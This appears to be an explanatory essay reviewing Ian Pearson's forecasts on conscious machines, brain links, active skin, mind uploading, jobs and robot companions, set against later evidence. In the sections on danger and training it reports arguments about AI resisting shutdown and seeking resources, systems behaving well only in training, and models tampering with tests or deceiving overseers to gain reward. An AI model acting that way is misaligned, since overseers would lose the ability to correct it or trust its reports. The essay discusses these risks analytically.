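In 2005 Pearson told reporters that emotions were one of the "primary reasons" for building conscious machines. He wanted an aircraft's computer, for example, to be "more terrified of crashing than I am", so that it would do everything it could to stay in the air. The idea has some appeal, because designers cannot list every emergency, and a machine that dreaded crashing would look for a way out of any of them.

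Engineers can get most of that benefit without making the aircraft feel fear. They can write a control program that heavily penalizes any action likely to end in a crash, and the program will avoid those actions whether or not it feels anything. Real terror might make the aircraft less safe, since frightened pilots sometimes freeze or fix their attention on one instrument. It would also raise a moral problem, because the airline would be making a conscious being suffer whenever the weather turned bad.

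A fear of destruction could also cause trouble on the ground, because it gives a machine a reason to stop people from switching it off. Pearson later worried about machines turning against people, but the fear he had wanted aircraft to have would make that more likely.

### Plagues, dictators and the Terminator

Pearson had been pessimistic about a conflict with machines since his essay of about 1995. In it he imagined several new species, some artificial and some part human, competing for resources with "Homo ludditus", his name for people who reject enhancement. In the *Terminator* films, unenhanced humans defeat the machines that try to exterminate humanity, which he called "an unlikely outcome". An estimate that humans would be extinct by 2200 seemed optimistic to him "in this light". He also thought people might go to war with each other as they lost their jobs to machines and came to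 fear losing control. However, he expected much of the extinction to be voluntary, with many people gradually moving into machines and leaving their bodies behind.

The most alarming dates come from the wild cards in the 2005 timeline. Neild and Pearson give 2020 for the "rise of a global machine dictator", 2025 for networks that become conscious and refuse to co-operate, and 2030 for "Elimination by smart machines". Each wild card's date is the earliest the event could happen, not a forecast. The same list includes hostile aliens from 2010 and faster-than-light travel from 2100. The editors based the list on an idea by John Petersen of the Arlington Institute, a futurist organisation, to make readers consider extreme events.

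The main timeline's warnings are more ordinary, and its dates are forecasts. It predicts autonomous weapons permitted to fire at their own discretion in 2008–2012, AI as a major military threat in 2013–2017 and a war fought entirely between robot armies in 2016–2020. No such war has happened. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that drones able to attack without an operator's control had hunted fighters in Libya the year before, though it remains disputed whether the drones chose their own targets. These dangers come from people using machines as weapons, whether or not the machines have desires of their own.

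After he left BT, Pearson spoke more about what machines might want. In 2016 he told Business Insider that a superhuman and possibly conscious DeepMind computer "could be the beginning of the end, really". In a 2018 interview with the Russian state news agency Sputnik, he went further, suggesting that an AI might see people as a threat, or as a plague the world would be better without. If it were billions of times smarter than people, he said, it could destroy them "fairly easily". Asked whether AI that copied itself could replace humans completely, he called this "entirely possible". He put no probability on any of these outcomes, and he also said that AI would of course be helpful.

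### Danger without consciousness

In both interviews Pearson linked the danger to great intelligence, which is enough to make a machine dangerous even without consciousness. A guided missile, the kind of machine he worked on in the early 1980s, is dangerous to its target without feeling anything toward it. Steve Omohundro argued more generally in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a capable system with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running and gather resources. It can't achieve the goal if someone switches it off or takes its resources away, so it has a reason to resist even if it feels no fear or resentment.

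Many later warnings concern how developers train AI. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave an influential one in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that training makes systems good at whatever developers can measure, which may drift from what people want. It might also produce systems that seek influence and behave well in training because that helps them gain it. Suppose a company rewards a model whenever the company's tests find no faults in a program. The model can earn the reward by fixing the faults or by interfering with the tests, and training may encourage interference if it is easier. A more capable model will find more ways to interfere, some of which could involve deceiving the people in charge.

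Researchers can look for this behaviour and try to change the training, but nobody knows how to test whether a machine regards humanity as a plague. Christiano's argument also applies to the digital networks that Pearson thought could never be conscious, so even if he is right, their lack of consciousness doesn't make them safe.

### Waiting for the brain link

Pearson's main safeguard was to delay building such powerful machines until people could link their brains to them. In his 2009 article, he wrote that building them sooner would perhaps be unwise, because otherwise "we face a potential Terminator scenario". He thought regulation might hold the machines back, but that military competition and the desire for advantage might defeat it. According to the International Business Times, he repeated the advice to wait at the Dubai conference in 2018, saying he did not think it safe to develop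 superhuman computers "until we have a direct link".

However, he usually expected the machines to arrive before the brain link. In the essay of about 1995, computers overtake people in around 2015, and the link comes some time later. In 2016 he thought machines might be conscious by 2020 or 2025, but he expected brain links good enough to create a convincing virtual world only around 2045 to 2050, and he doubted that governments would let most people use them. That leaves at least twenty years without the protection he considered necessary. The 2005 timeline has the safer order, with a full brain link in the 2020s and superior robots in the 2030s. But in Emerj's *Emerging Tech "Hype Bubbles" vs Real Influence*, an interview about which technologies would matter most, he argued that smarter-than-human AI may be much easier to create than an enhanced brain. If so, his safeguard would require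 developers to stop work on such AI for decades until brain enhancement caught up.

He also proposed a human veto. In 2009 he imagined leaders using conscious machines to find wiser decisions, and saw that this could become "another form of Terminator scenario", in which people gradually hand over their decisions without any war. He wanted society to work out which parts of human decision-making were worth keeping and to make every machine decision subject to them. People would also be able to switch their links off. A veto is more practical than waiting for the brain link, because a government or company can require human approval now. But the person approving a decision has to understand it, and Pearson expected the machines to weigh far more factors at once than any human could.

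## What did he think would become of human bodies, minds, work and relationships?

Pearson expected machines to overtake people, and people to survive by joining with them. He described how this would happen in the essay of about 1995 that predicted computers would surpass people around 2015. He wrote it as "we", so he may have had co-authors, but the surviving web copy carries only his name, and the website may have added the heading. The copy is undated, and the approximate year comes from its remark about chips that people had developed "even in 1995".

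### From Homo sapiens to Homo machinus

The newcomer in the essay is Robotus primus, a machine intelligence spread over many computers. Androids are only its tools, and its descendants soon replace even its best versions. Pearson expected a direct brain link that could both read thoughts and insert them, perhaps just a few years after machines match people. Those who accept the link become Homo cyberneticus and gain a large advantage at once, because they can think with outside computers that are already smarter than they are. Pearson compared people who refuse the link to those who rejected information technology in the 1990s and shut themselves out of work.

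Homo cyberneticus would still have an ordinary human body. Pearson thought many of the same people would also accept genetic changes, perhaps choosing genes that worked well with the link, and he called the result Homo hybridus. It would make Homo cyberneticus obsolete because it had a better body, and Homo optimus (people improved by genetics alone) because it had the link. As the outside hardware improved, more and more of a hybrid's thinking would take place there, until the death of the body was only "a minor inconvenience". The hybrid would then become Homo machinus, which would exist as information, could travel at the speed of light and might eventually merge with Robotus primus.

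The body might come to seem redundant if most of a person's computing power lay outside it. Suppose a link gives a woman as much computing power outside her skull as inside it, and the outside part doubles every two years. After ten years, the machine has 32 times the power of her brain, or 97% of the total. After twenty years, it has 1,024 times, or 99.9%, so losing her brain would reduce her computing power by about a thousandth. But her brain might hold the memories and wishes that made her a particular person, or be the only part that felt anything.

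The earlier steps depend on more capable people displacing less capable ones. Companies do compete roughly that way, but people can decline an upgrade and survive if they can still earn or own enough. The Amish refuse much modern technology, and their population doubles about every twenty years.

### Active skin

Pearson had a more practical design for connecting bodies to computers, which he called active skin. It consisted of electronics printed on or embedded in the skin and linked to nerves, blood chemistry and outside computers. In an interview for Vice's *Ctrl+Alt+Orgasm*, he traced the idea to a 1990s experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which people passed on business card details by shaking hands. He dated his own invention to 2001.

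The outermost layer would be a thin membrane stuck to the skin. It could monitor the body, display video or vibrate. Pearson told Smith in 2005 that these "video tattoos" would stay on for several days and could work as phones. Beneath the surface would be electronic capsules about the size of skin cells, connected to the nerves. He explained in Maxim's *Meet the Man Who Sees Networked Brains, Virtual Immortality, and Endless Orgasms* that the capsules could record the signals that make up a sensation and replay them later. He told Vice that people might also change gender by changing their outfit, because the clothes would feel like part of the body. His book for general readers, *You Tomorrow*, covers gender and careers, among other subjects.

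Neild and Pearson predicted that active skin would arrive between 2008 and 2012, and a version of its outer layer did. National Geographic's *Hair-thin ‘electronic skin’ monitors hearts and brains, controls video games* (2011) describes a stick-on patch that researchers had just demonstrated. The outer skin renews itself about every two weeks, so a patch like this stays on for between a few days and a week, much as Pearson had told Smith. Millions of people with diabetes now wear a sensor for ten days or more that measures glucose through a filament under the skin and sends the readings to a phone.

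Anything permanent has to sit deeper, in the dermis, where the nerves and blood vessels are. Ali Yetisen of the Technical University of Munich and colleagues have developed tattoo inks for this layer that change colour with the acidity of the blood, according to ChemistryViews' *Dermal Tattoo Sensors*. The inks contain no electronics and do not connect to nerves. No skin-based device on sale can record a touch and play it back.

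Pearson's dates for that ability are inconsistent. He told Vice in late 2015 that active skin could arrive in the 2040s and 2050s, but a few months later he told Maxim that recording and replaying sensations was "more 2020 technology than 2050 technology". The electronic skins of the time wrinkled, their layers separated and their circuits failed, according to The Conversation's *The next wearable technology could be your skin*. He also wrongly predicted that anyone who still had a smartphone in 2025 would be laughed at. *Prediction vs reality* (2025), a review of forecasts for that year by the market research company GWI, found that almost everyone had a smartphone, while only one consumer in twenty owned a virtual reality headset.

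### The direct brain link

The timeline puts both electronic brain implants and a "full direct brain link" in the 2020s. The implants exist. Nicholas Card and colleagues (2024) placed 256 electrodes in the brain of a man who could barely speak because of motor neurone disease. When he tried to talk, a computer turned the signals into words with 97.5% accuracy. Implants can also send signals into the brain. Sharlene Flesher and colleagues (2021) worked with a paralysed man who moved a robotic arm through electrodes in his brain. When the arm gripped an object, other electrodes made him feel touch in his own hand, and he completed tasks in about half the time he needed without that feeling.

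This is a two-way link, but a narrow one. Card's system reads the commands a man sends to his mouth, and Flesher's gives a man a feeling of pressure in his hand. To put in a thought, such as the memory of a street or the proof of a theorem, researchers would need to know which pattern of activity across a vast number of neurons makes up that thought in that person. Nobody knows how to find such a pattern, let alone produce it. Pearson acknowledged in 1995 that no one had yet put a thought into a human, and no one has since. With three years of the decade left, the full link looks very unlikely to arrive on time.

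In both experiments, surgeons had to open the skull. Pearson told Maxim that the eventual link "definitely will not be" a chip in the head. He expected doctors to inject tiny particles that would travel through the blood into the brain, attach to neurons and transmit the neurons' signals out. In 2025 Deblina Sarkar's group at MIT did part of this in mice. They joined microscopic wireless devices to immune cells and injected them into the blood. The cells carried the devices to an inflamed part of the brain, where the researchers used them to stimulate nearby neurons. The devices did not read the neurons' signals, but they entered the brain by a route close to the one Pearson had described.

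### Downloading a mind by 2050

Pearson became famous in 2005 for forecasting mind downloading, his term for copying a person's mind into a computer. He told Smith that by 2050 it would be feasible for the rich, "so when you die it's not a major career problem". Poorer people would probably have to wait until 2075 or 2080, when it would be routine. News agencies reported a shorter wait. The Daily Star's *Death could be a thing of past by 2050*, which carries AFP's report, says the technology would be limited to the rich for only "a decade or two more", although Pearson's dates are 25 to 30 years apart.

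The 2005 timeline lists among its wild cards an "Immortality chip" that people use to move into cyberspace, with 2075 as the earliest date. If the entry refers to people in general, that date agrees with what he told Smith about routine use. If it refers to the first person to make the move, the date is 25 years later than the one in the interview.

Downloading a mind would require scanning a brain in enough detail and running the result on a computer. Even if both are possible, it is unclear whether the copy would be the same person.

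**Scanning.** In 1986 researchers published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons. In 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons. The number of neurons mapped had therefore doubled every 4.3 years on average. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so at the same pace researchers would finish a complete map around 2107. To finish by 2050, they would need to double the size of their maps about every sixteen months. AI might make this possible, because much of the work is correcting mistakes in tracing neurons.

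The amount of data is also a problem. Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues (2024) needed 1.4 million gigabytes to map a cubic millimetre of human brain, and a whole brain is more than a million times as large. Their method also involves cutting the tissue into thousands of thin slices, so a person could not survive having their whole brain mapped this way. A wiring map also does not directly record the strength of each connection or the chemicals around it.

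Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned the fly map into a working computer model. When they activated its sugar-sensing neurons, the signals reached the neurons that a real fly uses to extend its mouthparts and feed. However, the model uses very simple neurons and does not learn, so it could not preserve what a particular fly had learned. In 2025 the Allen Institute, a brain research organisation in Seattle, and its Japanese partners used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse's entire cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons. They built a typical cortex from data on many mice rather than copying one animal's.

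Pearson based his 2050 date for downloading a human mind on the growth of computing power, which was the easiest part of the problem to extrapolate. The lack of data about an individual brain is a bigger obstacle, and meeting his date would require much faster progress in brain scanning than the record so far suggests.

**Is the copy you?** An essay in Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009) argues that if what matters in a brain is the computation it performs, an exact replica would have your memories, feel as you do and experience your consciousness. But if a future scanner left you unharmed and a technician started the copy on Monday, you and the copy would have had different experiences by Tuesday. If you died on Wednesday, the copy's survival might comfort your family, but it is hard to see how it would save you.

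A gradual transfer, like the one Moravec imagined, avoids having two of you at once. Scientific American (2021) describes a version that ends with a nurse throwing the old brain away. If the nurse kept the brain and a surgeon repaired it, there would again be two candidates for being you.

Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we should care about the continuation of our memories, intentions and character, not about whether the result is strictly the same person. On that view, an accurate download could be about as good as ordinary survival. Others, such as Eric Olson in *The Human Animal* (1997), hold that each of us is a living organism, so a download would be an excellent imitation of someone who had died. Better scanning technology would not settle the dispute. Pearson's joke about careers works on either view, because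 an employer could keep the worker's skills even if the worker was gone.

Pearson seemed untroubled by the idea of living without his body. In his 1995 essay, people keep backups of their minds and run several versions of themselves, which take turns in robot bodies. In 2016 he told Maxim that overpopulation might force people to share an android, and that without one "you're basically a brain in a jar in a big call center". He had already told Vice that he felt no particular emotional connection with his body and would be quite happy as a brain in a jar.

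### When brain power is worth nothing

The 1995 essay also argues that computers will devalue thinking as the industrial revolution devalued physical strength, reducing the value of brain power "to zero". Companies run entirely by machines would outcompete those that still employed people. Output could still grow, so everyone might live better without a job. By 2000 Pearson had a name for what would follow, the care economy, in which machines do the physical and mental work and people earn their living from human contact. The essay predicts a similar age of leisure and voluntary work, but says it "will not last long" because people will soon move into the machine world.

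Pearson did not expect the care economy to make most people rich. After leaving BT, he gave a talk to marketing professionals. The consultant Kim Tasso reported that he expected interpersonal skills to become more important as AI took over detailed knowledge, and that he expected pay to rise significantly for perhaps 1% of people and fall significantly for the other 99%.

Pearson's timeline puts "human free companies" in 2008–2012 and has people starting to notice AI as a cause of redundancy in 2013–2017. The redundancies came later, and in September 2025 Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, said AI had allowed the company to cut its customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. But most workers are still far from Pearson's endpoint. Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 53% of American employees use AI at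 work at least a few times a year, and only 16% use it daily.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 4.3 million jobs for home health and personal care aides in 2024 and projected that the number would grow 17% by 2034, compared with about 3% for all occupations. The bureau attributes this largely to an ageing population, which would need more carers with or without AI. The median aide earned $34,900 in 2024, compared with $49,500 for all workers. These wages fit Pearson's gloomy forecast about pay better than the idea that human contact will become highly valued once machines do everything else.

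Pearson also concludes too quickly that people's work will be worthless once machines do it better. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for about two decades, yet people still pay to watch humans play. This supports his prediction of a care economy, since customers sometimes want a person for the person's sake. But it also counts against his claim that human brain power will be worth nothing, because a chess player is selling brain power. His argument is much stronger where customers care only about the result, as with a tax return.

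He was closer on where people would work. GWI reports that BT estimated in 2000 that 25% of people would work from home by 2025. The pandemic caused the shift to remote work, and GWI puts the actual share working remotely in a typical week at 37%.

### Robot partners and synthetic friends

The care economy depends on people preferring human company, but the same 2000 paper suggests that some of our friends may be synthetic and that we may not know which. If people accept machines as friends or lovers, they have less reason to pay one another for company.

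Pearson's best-known forecast on this subject comes from a 2015 report on the future of sex. Bondara, a British sex toy retailer, commissioned it, partly to advertise its own devices, according to Larson's *Of course we’ll all be having sex with robots by 2050*. IBTimes UK's *Humanoid robots* reports that Pearson expected virtual sex to be as casual as browsing pornography by 2030, and many people to have toys that worked with virtual reality by 2035. IBTimes UK's *Rise of the sexbot* quotes his prediction that some people would have sex with robots "as early as 2025", but that the practice was unlikely to overtake sex between humans until 2050.

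The *Sun* turned this into "Women Will Be Having More Sex With Robots Than Men by 2025", which made the crossover 25 years earlier and changed a forecast about people in general into one about women. Business Standard's *Women to swap men for sex robots by 2025* made the same changes, and Complex (2016) repeated the claim after the *Sun* revived it. Scheutz and Arnold's survey from about that time, *Are We Ready for Sex Robots?*, gave little support to the emphasis on women, as it found them less inclined than men to consider sex robots appropriate.

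Pearson rejected the headline in Know Your Meme's *Futurologist Who Predicted We'd Be 'Having Sex With Robots By 2025'* (2024). He said that he had written "starting in 2025", with robots perhaps catching up with humans by 2050, and that this was probably still accurate. The claim about 2025 was very safe, because sex robots already existed in 2015 in the form of mechanised dolls. The computer scientist Kate Devlin pointed this out at a London debate that year, recorded in Virtual Futures' *Fucking Machines* (2015). Pearson was bolder at the debate than in his report. He said that smart machines might appear within ten years and would "demand their own sex lives", which no machine has done.

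Far more people use companion software than companion robots. In *Counterfeit Connections* (2025), Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute reported that 19% of American adults had chatted with an AI system designed to simulate a romantic partner. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit, found in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) that 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion and that about a third had used one for friendship, romance or other social purposes. These figures don't show that people prefer chatbots to other people, but Pearson's cautious remark about synthetic friends has proved more accurate than any of his forecasts about robot lovers. He was wrong about one detail, since most users of these companions know that they are talking to a machine.
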